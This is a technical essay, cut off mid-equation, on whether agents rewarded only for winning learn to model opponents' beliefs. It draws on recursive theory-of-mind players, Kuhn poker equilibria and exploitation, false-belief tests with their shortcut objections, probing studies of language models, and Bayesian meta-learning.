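# Whether agents rewarded only for winning learn to model their opponents' beliefs

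## What does it mean to model an opponent's beliefs, and how can one test for it?

An opponent model is any representation that predicts an opponent's next action, general strategy or beliefs. Modelling beliefs is part of what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to infer what another agent believes, knows, wants or intends, and to use those inferences. People rely on this ability in many competitive games. A poker player who bluffs, for example, wants the others to form a false belief about the cards. Programs now beat strong humans at several such games, and some learned from little more than wins and losses. It is hard to establish whether that training leads a program to represent what its opponents believe, because a program can often win by simpler means.

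The usual training method is reinforcement learning, trial and error that makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. The learning program, or agent, observes the game, picks an action and from time to time receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into probabilities for its next action, and training shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher reward. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on testing language models for theory of mind, write the goal of an agent *i* as

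$$\pi^{i*} = \arg\max_{\pi^i} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^i \;\middle|\; s_1, \pi^{-i}\right]$$

that is, the policy with the highest expected total reward over *T* steps, starting from state $s_1$, given the policies $\pi^{-i}$ of everyone else. Outcome reward is the special case in which the signal depends only on how the game ended: zero at every step until the last, then for instance +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The opponents' policies appear in the formula, so the best way to play depends on who is on the other side. Their beliefs do not appear. Training favours a representation of those beliefs only so far as it wins more games.

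The opponents often come from self-play, in which the agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself. These copies improve along with the agent but also share its habits, and a policy can fit those habits closely without containing anything that would help against an unfamiliar opponent.

Beliefs matter most in games with hidden information. Both chess players see the whole board, but a poker player has to guess the others' cards from the betting. When players see different things, they can form different beliefs, some of which will be wrong.

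### A ladder of representations

Hide-and-seek with two hiding places is about the smallest game that shows these differences. In each round, the hider and seeker simultaneously pick left or right, and the seeker wins if their choices match. A seeker might represent any of the following about the hider, listed from least to most demanding.

| What the seeker represents | Example |
|---|---|
| Action frequencies | The hider picked right in 6 of the last 10 rounds |
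| Strategy type | The hider changes sides after every loss |
| What the hider can see | The hider was facing away during the early rounds |
| What the hider believes, truly or falsely | The hider thinks the left-hand place is open, though someone has since locked it |
| What the hider believes about the seeker | The hider expects the seeker to go left |

Only the last two rows describe belief modelling, which means representing what another agent takes to be true, including when that agent is wrong. The row about seeing comes close but doesn't qualify, because a seeker can register that the hider was facing away without concluding anything about what the hider thinks. Inferring hidden facts is a separate skill and has no row. A poker player can work out that the opponent holds a king by reasoning only about the cards, but working out that the opponent suspects the player of holding a king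 requires reasoning about the opponent's beliefs.

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, formalized parts of this ladder by programming artificial players of hide-and-seek. Their simplest learner, 0-ToM, attributes no mental states to the opponent and treats it as a biased coin whose bias may drift. It assumes that the opponent picks left with probability $s(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and after each round it adjusts its estimate of $x$ in proportion to the gap between what it predicted and what the opponent did. If it assumes no drift, its prediction converges to the fraction of rounds in which the opponent picked left.

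The next player up, 1-ToM, assumes its opponent is a 0-ToM. It estimates what a 0-ToM would expect it to do, given the play so far, and uses this estimate to predict the opponent's move. The estimate is a second-order belief, a belief about what another agent believes. A 2-ToM assumes its opponent could be a 0-ToM or a 1-ToM and estimates which one it is from how it plays. Higher levels are built the same way. Players at every level use their prediction to calculate the expected payoff of each option and choose the better one, except when random noise changes the choice.

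(Question-and-answer tests start the count one lower. *Where does Anne think the marble is?* counts as a first-order question in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), though a correct answer requires a belief about Anne's belief.)

### One move, several explanations

Suppose the seeker has gone left in 7 of the first 10 rounds, and the hider uses this count to estimate a 0.7 chance that the seeker will go left next. If a win scores +1 and a loss scores −1, the hider's expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for hiding on the right and −0.4 for hiding on the left, so it hides on the right. A seeker that models the hider's belief can work this out and go right.

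Another seeker has learned only the rule "after many lefts, go right", because that move tended to win in earlier games and training made it more frequent. This seeker doesn't represent the hider's expectation, but it also goes right. So does a seeker that follows win-stay, lose-shift (repeat a choice that won, change one that lost) and has just lost on the left. All three win the round, so outcome reward strengthens whatever each of them did.

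Playing more rounds may not distinguish a seeker that models the hider's beliefs from one that follows the rule "go right whenever lefts outnumber rights, and otherwise go left". Ties aside, the two make the same moves against a hider that counts every round. Telling them apart requires a hider whose belief differs from what the full record suggests. For example, if the seeker has gone left seven times and then right three times, a hider that arrived for only the last three rounds has seen only rights, so it expects another and hides on the left. A seeker that models this belief goes left and wins, while one that follows the rule goes right and loses. If the rule is changed to count only the rounds this hider saw, the two seekers agree again. Much of the dispute about testing is over how much a rule can be patched in this way before it amounts to a model of belief.

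This ambiguity also arises in practice. Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017), in *Reading wild minds*, had 39 primates from seven species play hide-and-seek for food against keepers who followed instructions from these same algorithms. On average, the animals won against a keeper with a fixed bias towards one hand and lost about equally to 0-ToM and 1-ToM. Simulations showed that this pattern of scores was equally compatible with a player that tracks frequencies without modelling minds and with a 1-ToM player that mistakes the keeper for a partner trying to help. The researchers could not distinguish between the two from the scores, so they analysed the order of the animals' choices.

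### Tests of play and prediction

One test is to change the opponent. An agent that has memorised good moves against its training partners should do badly against an unfamiliar opponent with different habits, while an agent that models its opponents should adjust. The test works only if the best reply differs between opponents. Riemer and colleagues propose measuring this difference by playing the best reply to one opponent against another from the pool and recording how many fewer points it scores than the best reply to that second opponent.

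They also distinguish two abilities that people tend to conflate as "theory of mind". Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict another agent's behaviour, which most benchmarks measure by asking questions. They score it by the distance between predicted and actual behaviour. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt to that agent in play. They score it by regret, which is the reward the best possible reply would have earned minus the reward the agent earned.

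Their demonstration used rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats a single move for 100 rounds. Llama 2 70B Chat, a language model from 2023, predicted that opponent's move correctly 92 percent of the time. Yet it scored 0.86 points a round below perfect play, compared with 1 point below for choosing at random. It would have scored only 0.12 below if it had acted on its own predictions. Newer models adapt much better. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to increasingly sophisticated rock-paper-scissors opponents and outperformed human participants.

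Adapting is still weak evidence of belief modelling. The best adapter in the experiment by Riemer and colleagues, with a regret of 0.08 a round, was a small table of values indexed by the previous round's moves. Functional theory of mind, as they define it, does not require an explicit model of anyone's mind, because reinforcement learning methods with and without such models can express the same behaviours. That definition is sensible for someone who wants a useful assistant, but it does not settle whether reward for winning produces a representation of beliefs, which depends on how the agent wins. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, illustrate the distinction with multiplication, where a lookup table can give every answer a person would without carrying out the procedure.

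An agent's forecast of its opponent's move is a finer measure than whether it wins. In hide-and-seek, a seeker should go right whenever it thinks the hider is more likely to be there, so forecasts of 55 percent and 90 percent produce the same move. If the experimenter programmed the hider and knows that the true figure is 90 percent, the first forecast is worse. But an agent may forecast actions accurately just from how often the opponent has taken each one. With a programmed opponent, the experimenter can also separately score the agent's report of what the opponent *expects*, as *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) did for language models.

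Another test works backwards from a player's choices. The researcher writes several candidate models of the player as equations, fits each to the recorded sequence of moves, and checks which predicts the moves best. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau did this with 26 people who played the same algorithms, with the same feedback, under two descriptions, once as hide-and-seek against other people and once as a choice between slot machines. On average, people won slightly when they thought they had human opponents and lost slightly when they thought they were gambling. Models with recursive beliefs best explained their choices only in the hide-and-seek version.

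Sohail and colleagues applied the method to people and language models in a game between an employee, who may shirk, and an employer, who may inspect. Their candidates included a learner that tracks only its own payoffs, one that tracks the opponent's past choices, and one that also anticipates how its own choices will influence the opponent. The last fitted the human data best. But the method can only rank the candidates on the list, so even a network that works in some way nobody wrote down will be closest to one of them.

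### False-belief tasks and the shortcut objection

In the classic test from developmental psychology, the child being tested only watches. Sally places a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is gone, Anne moves it to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she returns. The test works only if Sally's belief is false, because otherwise a child could pass by saying where the marble is.

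Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues brought this test to neural networks in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). They trained a network, ToMnet, to watch agents move around a small grid and predict what they would do next. Each agent's goal was to reach one particular object, but it had to visit another square first, and when it arrived there the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent could see only nearby squares, so it missed some of the swaps. ToMnet saw the whole grid, but it still predicted that an agent would change course after a swap the agent could see and continue towards the object's old location after a swap it could not see. It did so even when its training had included no swaps.

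ToMnet observed agents without playing against them, and its training rewarded accurate prediction, so the result gives no direct evidence about what an agent learns from being rewarded for winning. A network could also get most of the prediction right without modeling beliefs, by learning that events far from an agent have little effect on what the agent does next. The effect ToMnet learned did fade gradually with distance, even though the agents' vision cut off sharply. A later version also predicted the agents' reported beliefs, but those reports were a side output of the agents' networks and were not used to choose their actions.

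This kind of doubt is much older than neural networks. Western scrub-jays tend to move their hidden food if another bird watched them hide it. This could mean that the jay knows what its rival knows, but Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues explain in *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind* that the jay would do as well with a rule about which way the rival's head was pointing. They take the general objection from the psychologists Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli, who argue that behaviour is evidence of theory of mind only if it requires an inference about mental states *in addition to* whatever the animal could do with observable cues. Experiments in which chimpanzees compete for food faced the same objection. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot that passes the mirror test of self-recognition because an engineer programmed it to raise its arm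 to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot.

Taken to its limit, the objection would rule out every behavioural test, since some rule over observable cues can always reproduce a finite set of answers. It is more useful to identify the particular shortcut that could pass each test and build a version where that shortcut fails. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), a small language model scored 0.94 on belief questions when the story mentioned only one possible answer, which the model could copy. When the story mentioned two, it scored 0.28, below the 0.50 expected by chance. Some shortcuts are easy to find in advance. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) describes an audit that asks an advanced language model how one might cheat on a dataset, then checks whether particular words give the answers away.

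Penn and Povinelli's own proposed test is harder to pass without modelling what the experimenter can see. The subject tries on several visors, learns which ones block its sight, and then has to predict how an experimenter wearing one will behave. The visors look equally opaque from a distance, and the subject has never seen how people act while wearing them, so it can't rely on a learned link between the cue and the behaviour.

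Language models have also passed theory-of-mind tests, only for later controls to cast doubt on the results. GPT-4 solved 75 percent of one set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do, but models that had passed such tasks then failed when the stories were changed slightly. On stories generated to be as difficult as possible, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9 percent, according to a 2025 result cited in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026). Models that reason at length before answering are more robust, and in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) they failed completely on only two of the altered versions. That removes one argument against them, but robustly answering a question about Sally is still literal theory of mind, and is little evidence of how the same model would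 act when playing against her.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can inspect the internal workings of an artificial player, unlike those of a jay. The simplest step is to ask the player what it believes about the game, but a language model's answer may not match the information it carries. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) compared such answers with the output of probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a given fact from a network's internal activity. The probes used activity from the moment before the model chose its move. In four of five comparisons, the probe recovered the hidden fact, such as an opponent's card, more accurately than the model stated it.

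Any probe might do the inference itself, using raw observations that the network has merely stored. Sobotka and colleagues checked for this by training the same kind of classifier directly on the visible history of the game. It performed nearly as well as the probe only when predicting the opponent's mix of actions, which is little more than a frequency. It stayed near chance on quantities that require more inference, so the network must have done some of that inference. Even then, a probe may not show that the network models its opponent's beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues use "internal beliefs" to mean the network's own estimates of hidden facts. A probe that finds the opponent's card shows only that the network has inferred the card. To show belief modelling, the probe would have to find what the *opponent* takes to be true, in cases where that differs from the truth.

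A probe also can't show whether the network uses the information that the probe reads. To test this, researchers alter the network's internal activity and check whether its behaviour changes. Sobotka and colleagues pushed the models' activity in the direction that the probe associated with a different opponent strategy. The models' choices made limited use of the information. In simple two-action games, play moved towards what suited that strategy in about 70 percent of trials, where chance is 50 percent. In the poker variant, one of the models stayed at about chance.

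Sahin and colleagues used a similar intervention on the false-belief task. They ran an open language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on pairs of stories that differed in whether the character saw the object move. They copied the output of single attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) from one run into the other and measured how the answer changed. One group of heads in the middle layers signalled that the character's belief was out of date, and a later group retrieved the corresponding answer.

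They then replaced the character with a photograph taken before the object moved, and then with a few lines of Python in which one variable either copies a list or points to the same list. Largely the same attention heads affected the answers in all three versions. Across all 1,920 heads, the pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.87 with the pattern for code and at 0.76 with that for photographs. A signal extracted from the photograph stories shifted the answers about beliefs slightly more than the signal from the belief stories did.

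So the model can pass the Sally-Anne test with a mechanism that detects when a record no longer matches the world, whether a person or a thing holds the record. Sahin and colleagues do not rule out that some further processing is specific to beliefs. Their finding is a reason not to treat a passed test as proof of a special faculty for minds, but it is much weaker evidence against belief modelling as defined here. A general mechanism still represents Sally's belief if it correctly tracks what she takes to be true and influences the answer accordingly.

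## Does winning require a model of the opponent's beliefs?

The answer depends on what counts as winning. A player can often avoid losing on average without knowing anything about the opponent. To win as much as possible, it needs to know something about the particular opponent it faces, but not necessarily what that opponent believes.

The difference is clearest in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Hide-and-seek is one of these. Suppose the seeker goes left with probability $p$ and the hider with probability $q$, and a win scores +1 and a loss −1. The seeker's expected score is

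$$u(p,q) = (2p-1)(2q-1)$$

If $p$ is one half, the first bracket is zero and the seeker breaks even whatever the hider does. The hider can protect itself in the same way. When both play at random, neither gains by departing alone, so these are equilibrium strategies. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value $v$, the average score that one player can guarantee and the other can hold it to:

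$$v = \max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the two players' strategies, which may involve chance. An equilibrium strategy for the first player earns at least $v$ against every possible $y$. The calculation is based on the most damaging strategy that the rules allow, so a player could in principle work out its own strategy from the rules before meeting an opponent.

A seeker who plays at random is safe but gains nothing when the hider is predictable. If the hider goes left 70 percent of the time, a seeker who always goes left averages 0.4 a round, while the random seeker still averages zero. Departing from equilibrium to profit from a particular opponent's errors is called exploitation. It is risky, because a hider who notices can start going right every time. In rock-paper-scissors programming contests, random play earns only an average score, according to *How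 much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013). The winning program in 2000 looked for patterns in its opponents' play and allowed for the possibility that they were doing the same to it.

### The queen in Kuhn poker

A player can get far in Kuhn poker, the simplest version of poker, without modeling the opponent's beliefs, even though poker seems to require it. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card from a deck of three: a jack, a queen and a king. The first player can bet one more chip or check, which means passing the turn without betting. After a check, the opponent can also check or bet. A player facing a bet can call by matching it, or fold and give up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

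Suppose the player holds the queen and checks, and the opponent bets. Before the bet, the opponent was equally likely to hold the king or the jack. If it bets with every king and a third of its jacks, then

$$P(\text{king} \mid \text{bet}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot 1}{\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13} = \frac34$$

The pot now holds three chips and calling costs one. The player wins three chips a quarter of the time and loses one chip otherwise, so calling has an expected value of ¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0, the same as folding. The player needed a belief about a card, which it derived from the deck and an assumed betting strategy without estimating what this opponent thinks.

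Although calling and folding are worth the same here, the player can't choose between them arbitrarily. If it never called, the opponent could profit by bluffing with every jack. If the player always bets with the king, an opponent holding the jack can infer from a check that the player has the queen. A bluff then wins the two chips in the pot if the player folds and loses one chip if the player calls. If the player calls with probability $c$, the bluff is worth $2(1-c) - c = 2 - 3c$ on average, which is zero when the player calls two-thirds of the time.

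*Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) gives the full set of equilibrium strategies. The first player can bet with the king at any frequency $\gamma$ from 0 to 1, as long as it bets with the jack at frequency $\gamma/3$ and calls with the queen at frequency $(1+\gamma)/3$. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy, which is to bluff with a third of its jacks and call with a third of its queens.

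A player can bluff at exactly the right rate without representing anyone's state of mind, so a bluff alone is poor evidence of belief modelling. *Readable Minds* (2026), a study of language models playing poker, therefore counted bluffs that an agent made regardless of its opponent separately from those it made because it expected that opponent to fold. Even that expectation is a forecast of an action, which may or may not rest on a model of beliefs.

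### Profiting from a fixed opponent

In Kuhn poker, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand when both players use equilibrium strategies. A first player who keeps to an equilibrium strategy loses just as much against an opponent who bluffs far too often, provided that opponent avoids obvious blunders such as folding a king. To come out ahead, the first player has to depart from that strategy and exploit the opponent's errors.

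If the opponent bluffs with a fraction $b$ of its jacks, calling with the queen is worth $(3b-1)/(1+b)$ chips on average. Hoehn and colleagues tested their programs against six fixed opponents, one of which bluffed with 80 percent of its jacks and another with 17 percent. Calling earns about 0.78 chips against the first and loses about 0.42 against the second, so the player should always call the first and never the second. This decision requires only the opponent's bluffing frequency, which is the least demanding kind of opponent model.

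One poker program estimated how often its opponent bluffed with the jack and called with the queen, then played the best reply. Against a typical opponent, it took about 200 hands to get close to the maximum profit, but switching from exploration to exploitation after only 50 hands worked well against all six opponents. Another program in the same study had no model of the opponent. It kept scores for seven fixed strategies and favoured those that had earned the most, which is closer to how outcome reward works. This program learned more slowly and had not reached the maximum profit after 900 hands. Modelling how the opponent played therefore helped, but modelling its beliefs would have added nothing, because the opponents never changed how they played.

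Exploitation is harder in larger games. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, warn that existing methods are often vulnerable to errors in the model and to opponents who deliberately mislead it. One response is safe exploitation, which Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, define as trying to profit from an opponent's errors while guaranteeing at least the value of the game. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, judges that opponent modelling has had quite limited success so far in games with hidden information. Equilibrium play, meanwhile, misses potential winnings. Programs that approximate it have reached superhuman strength at poker, but Lisý (2024) notes that they tend to beat weak opponents only slightly.

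An equilibrium strategy also protects a player less when there are three or more players. In the known equilibria of three-player Kuhn poker, the second player can shift winnings from one rival to the other without reducing its own, so a rival can lose out despite playing its equilibrium strategy. Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022) tested a program for this game that models its opponents from their observed play, and it outperformed exact equilibrium strategies.

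### Opponents who learn

Knowing an opponent's beliefs is useful when they change how it plays. Suppose the opponent in Kuhn poker tracks how often the player calls its bluffs, and the player always bets with the king, as before. If the player calls a fraction $c$ of bluffs, a bluff is worth $2-3c$, so the opponent bluffs with every jack while its estimate of $c$ is below two-thirds and stops when the estimate rises above that. If the player has called 5 of the first 10 bluffs, the estimate is 0.5 and the opponent keeps bluffing. Six more calls in a row raise the estimate to 11/16, just over two-thirds, and the opponent stops.

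A player who tracks that estimate can now fold its queen to every bet, while one who tracks only the frequency of past bluffs keeps calling, and loses a chip to a king each time, until its average falls enough for it to fold. The opponent's belief is also false now, because the opponent still expects the player to call more than two-thirds of the time, but the player has stopped calling.

De Weerd and colleagues simulated contests between similar learners, ranging from zero-order to fourth-order agents. These agents are built much like 0-ToM, 1-ToM and the deeper hide-and-seek players, but they give more weight to recent actions. An agent capable of several orders relies more on those whose predictions have been right.

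The agents played rock-paper-scissors, two five-move versions of it, and a game called Limited Bidding. In Limited Bidding, each player has tokens worth 1 to 5 and uses each one once over five rounds, and the higher token wins the round. Random play guarantees an average score of zero in all four games. The table shows how agents did against opponents one order below them. Scores run from −1 to 1. Learning speed runs from 0 to 1 and sets how strongly the latest round changes an agent's beliefs.

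| Agent's order | Rock-paper-scissors | Limited Bidding |
|---|---|---|
| First | Mostly wins if its learning speed is above 0.1 | Wins on average if its learning speed is above 0.08 |
| Second | Wins by slightly less than the first-order agent did | Wins, but scores 0.13 less on average than the first-order agent did |
| Third | Wins by a small margin, and a fast learner can lose to a slow one | Scores above 0.1 only if the opponent doesn't learn |
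| Fourth | No advantage; the faster learner wins | No advantage; most matches end level on average |

The benefit shrinks at the third order because the second-order opponent keeps changing how deeply it reasons, which makes it hard to model. When a third-order agent outguesses it, all of its predictions start to fail, so it loses confidence in them and goes back to simple play. Its predictions then start to work again, and it returns to deeper reasoning.

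These results depend on opponents that are easy to predict. Each agent always picks the action it values most, and the more sophisticated agents assume their opponents reason and learn as they do. In the five-move version where two moves beat each choice, an opponent may have two equally good replies, and the advantage of theory of mind was smaller. Opponents that chose with some randomness would probably reduce that advantage too. De Weerd and colleagues also found that in simple games such as rock-paper-scissors, an agent seemed to gain more from remembering the opponent's past behaviour than from representing its mental states. In Limited Bidding, however, theory of mind had benefits beyond those of memory.

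Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, who formalized the hide-and-seek players, ran a similar contest over many more rounds in *Theory of Mind* (2014). They matched players from 0-ToM to 4-ToM and compared their scores after 512 rounds. The higher-level player always won on average, but by less when the gap in levels was wider. Higher-level players have more to infer about their opponents, which makes their predictions less accurate. Two players of the same level could not predict each other at all, which matters for self-play because the opponent is often an equal.

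They then simulated evolution by letting each type spread or decline according to its scores. When hide-and-seek was the only game, 0-ToM died out first, then 1-ToM, and so on until only the deepest type was left. With a game that rewarded coordination, the population settled into a mixture of 1-ToM and 2-ToM. Adding equilibrium players and simple reinforcement learners changed little, because the equilibrium players never persisted and the reinforcement learners survived only when matches were short.

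The two sets of simulations give different results on whether a fourth order is worth having in competition, probably in part because their agents learn differently. Devaine and colleagues' agents make near-optimal statistical inferences over hundreds of rounds, while de Weerd and colleagues' agents use a simple updating rule over 20 to 50 games. Both sets show that the first step, from tracking actions to modelling a learner's expectations, helps against opponents who learn from past actions. They don't show that a trained agent has to take this step. Xie and colleagues point out that in their own two-action game, simple reactive rules can lead to the same choices and payoffs.

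### Unfamiliar games

A vervet monkey that is losing a fight sometimes gives the alarm call for a leopard, and all the monkeys scatter. The caller may understand that the others fear leopards, or it may once have made the call by accident while losing a fight and repeated it because it worked. Both explanations predict the same success in a familiar situation. The economist Arthur Robson and colleagues, who use this example, argue that understanding others gives an advantage when situations keep changing.

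The simplest model comes from *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"* (Monte, Robalino and Robson, 2012). A player chooses one of two branches, and an opponent then chooses between the two outcomes on that branch. To choose well, the player has to know which outcome the opponent prefers on each branch. A naive player treats every combination of four outcomes as a new game and learns it only by playing it. A theory-of-mind player knows that opponents have stable preferences and remembers which outcome they chose from each pair. All players see the full history of play, and the pool of possible outcomes keeps growing.

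The result depends on how fast they arrive. With $n$ outcomes in the pool, there are about $n^2/2$ pairs to learn but $n^4$ possible games. Monte and colleagues assume that the pool reaches size $n$ after about $n^\alpha$ rounds, so a larger $\alpha$ means slower change. They prove that in the long run:

- if $\alpha$ is below 2, outcomes arrive too fast for either type to keep up;
- if $\alpha$ is between 2 and 4, the theory-of-mind player learns almost all of the opponent's preferences, while the naive player has met almost none of the possible games;
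- if $\alpha$ is above 4, both types learn nearly everything.

For example, when $\alpha = 3$ and the pool has 100 outcomes, a million rounds have passed. That is plenty of time to observe 4,950 pairs, but there are 100 million possible games, so the naive player has seen at most 1 percent of them. This share keeps falling as the pool grows.

Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2014), in *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"*, extended the argument to longer games and showed that the theory-of-mind type eventually takes over the population, even if its ability carries a small fixed disadvantage. They also ran an experiment in which people played 90 rounds of a similar game, knowing their own payoffs but not their opponents'. First movers learned their opponents' preferences but showed no significant learning of specific games. Those who reported fewer autistic traits tended to learn the preferences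 faster.

This is good evidence that modelling what others *want* helps in a changing world, but beliefs play little part in it. The games are not zero-sum, and players see every move. In longer games a player needs to know what others know about each other's preferences, but the public history of play gives everyone that knowledge at once, so no one has to track a false belief. The naive type is also a weak rival, since it responds the same way to every new game. Kimbrough and colleagues concede that a naive type lucky enough to have the right response to every new game would be unbeatable in the long run, though they think such a type implausible. A neural network falls somewhere between these two naive types, because it can apply what it learned in one game to similar games.

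*Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) later reported a similar effect of novelty in simulations of a negotiation game that mixes cooperation and competition. Two agents make rival offers to trade coloured chips with a third, which accepts the better offer if it would benefit from the trade. Players use the chips to move across a board of coloured tiles towards their goals. When the board and goals stayed the same for 1,000 practice games, a zero-order agent with a zero-order rival gained 14.8 points from negotiating, and a first-order agent with the same kind of rival gained 16.8. When every game used a new board, the zero-order agent gained nothing and the first-order agent gained 22.0. Second- and third-order reasoning added smaller benefits, and fourth-order reasoning added no significant benefit.

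The contrast is so large partly because the zero-order agent learns about each board separately. There are 5²⁵ possible boards, so it almost never sees one twice, and it keeps asking for all the chips. An agent that generalized across similar boards would surely do better than zero. De Weerd and colleagues note that on a familiar board, even a zero-order agent can learn to act as if it took the responder's goal into account, although it can't represent that anyone has a goal.

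Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, tries to combine such conditions into one rule for when an agent should reason about another's mind. The agent does so when

$$\lambda_1 \, IA + \lambda_2 (1 - AT) + \lambda_3 \, |RS - 1| > \theta$$

$IA$ measures how much the two sides' information differs, and $AT$ measures how well the agent can derive a solution to the conflict. $RS$ is the agent's own sophistication divided by its estimate of the opponent's. The agent then decides separately whether to trust the result. Gurney also scores the accuracy of the agent's model of its opponent separately from the agent's behaviour, which is useful when a player can win for reasons other than having an accurate model.

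Nobody has yet tested Gurney's proposed rule, and Gurney leaves the weights and several of the model's functions unspecified. Gurney calls different information a necessary condition, but in the formula the other two terms can exceed the threshold without it. Gurney acknowledges this tension but doesn't resolve it. Gurney also cites the negotiation study as showing that higher-order reasoning does harm in simple settings, but de Weerd and colleagues found a small benefit there. The term for solvable games fits the queen in Kuhn poker, where a player can calculate a safe reply. It fits exploitation less well, because the trivial solution to rock-paper-scissors only breaks even, while modelling a predictable opponent earns more.

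### When success depends on a belief

In some games, a player succeeds by changing what others believe. For example, a traitor in a hidden-role game survives if the others end up trusting it. Suppose its reward is $1-b$, where $b$ is the probability an observer assigns, at the end, to it being the traitor. To choose between two remarks, the traitor then has to predict which will leave $b$ lower. The reward depends directly on the observer's belief, unlike in Kuhn poker, where only cards and chips determine the score.

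*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) builds this idea into a learning method. Opponent shaping means choosing actions partly for their effect on how another agent will behave later. Earlier methods often calculated how an action would change the other agent's policy parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This method instead shapes behavior through the beliefs that agents form about one another, so the representation of beliefs is built in from the start.

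An agent trained on outcome reward alone gets less feedback. It usually sees only whether the others voted it out, and never sees $b$, so it may just learn to make remarks that tend to come before favourable votes. A belief model is more useful when the same remark reassures one observer and alarms another because they have seen different things.

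## How could reward for winning alone produce such a model?

Reward for winning can lead an agent to model its opponent if the best reply depends on something hidden about the opponent and the history of play contains evidence of it. The agent tends to do better in games where it uses this evidence, so training strengthens whatever computation inside the agent extracts it. This happens without anyone telling the agent that opponents differ, and even though a score of +1 doesn't indicate why the agent won.

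### Two kinds of opponent

The earlier hide-and-seek game can be played with heads and tails instead of left and right, with the player scoring +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. Half of the opponents play heads 80 percent of the time, and the other half play heads 20 percent. The player sees the opponent's move after each round but never sees which kind of opponent it has. A player without memory averages zero whatever it does, because heads and tails are equally common across the pool.

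A player with memory can work out how probable each type of opponent is. If $\theta$ stands for the type and $x_t$ for the opponent's move in round $t$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{1:t-1})\; P(\theta \mid x_{1:t-1})}{\sum_{\theta'} P(x_t \mid \theta', x_{1:t-1})\; P(\theta' \mid x_{1:t-1})}$$

The numerator multiplies the type's previous probability by the chance that this type would make the move just seen. Dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. After one head, the probability of the heads-heavy type is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The next move is heads with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so playing heads earns 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 on average.

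| Moves seen | Probability of heads-heavy type | Probability that next move is heads | Expected score of best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One head | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Two heads | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Three heads | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| One head, one tail | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A player that knew the type for certain would earn 0.6. As the last row shows, a head and a tail cancel out, so the player only has to remember $d$, the number of heads minus the number of tails it has seen. The odds of the heads-heavy type are $4^d$ to 1, so $d$ determines the probability of each type, even if the player's memory doesn't store it as a probability.

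### How training finds the evidence

An agent can learn to act on these probabilities without calculating them. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain that the training games are already "implicitly filtered according to Bayes' rule". In 100 games, 50 against each type, about 32 of the games against heads-heavy opponents open with two heads, and so do about 2 of the others. Of the 34 games that open this way, 32 are against the heads-heavy type, which is the 0.94 in the table. The opponent's third move is heads in about 26 of the 34, so playing heads there gives an average reward of (26 − 8)/34, or 0.53. An agent that learns which choice wins more often after two heads therefore acts as if it had applied the formula.

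To do this, the agent needs a memory. In a recurrent network, a single function $f$ takes the last action $a$, the last observation $o$ and the previous memory state $m$, and produces the next policy and the next memory state:

$$(\pi_t, m_t) = f(a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}, m_{t-1})$$

If seeing two heads leaves the memory in the same state as seeing two tails, the network has to treat both kinds of opponent alike, and it earns nothing. A small change to $f$ that separates the two states lets the network reply slightly differently to each opponent. When those replies earn more, training strengthens both the replies and the difference in memory that made them possible.

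The speed of this process depends on how much more the new behaviour earns and how common it is to begin with. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) connects reinforcement learning to the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, which describes how strategies spread through a population. Several standard learning rules follow that equation when their steps are very small. With two competing behaviours, it reduces to

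$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x} = k\,\Delta$$

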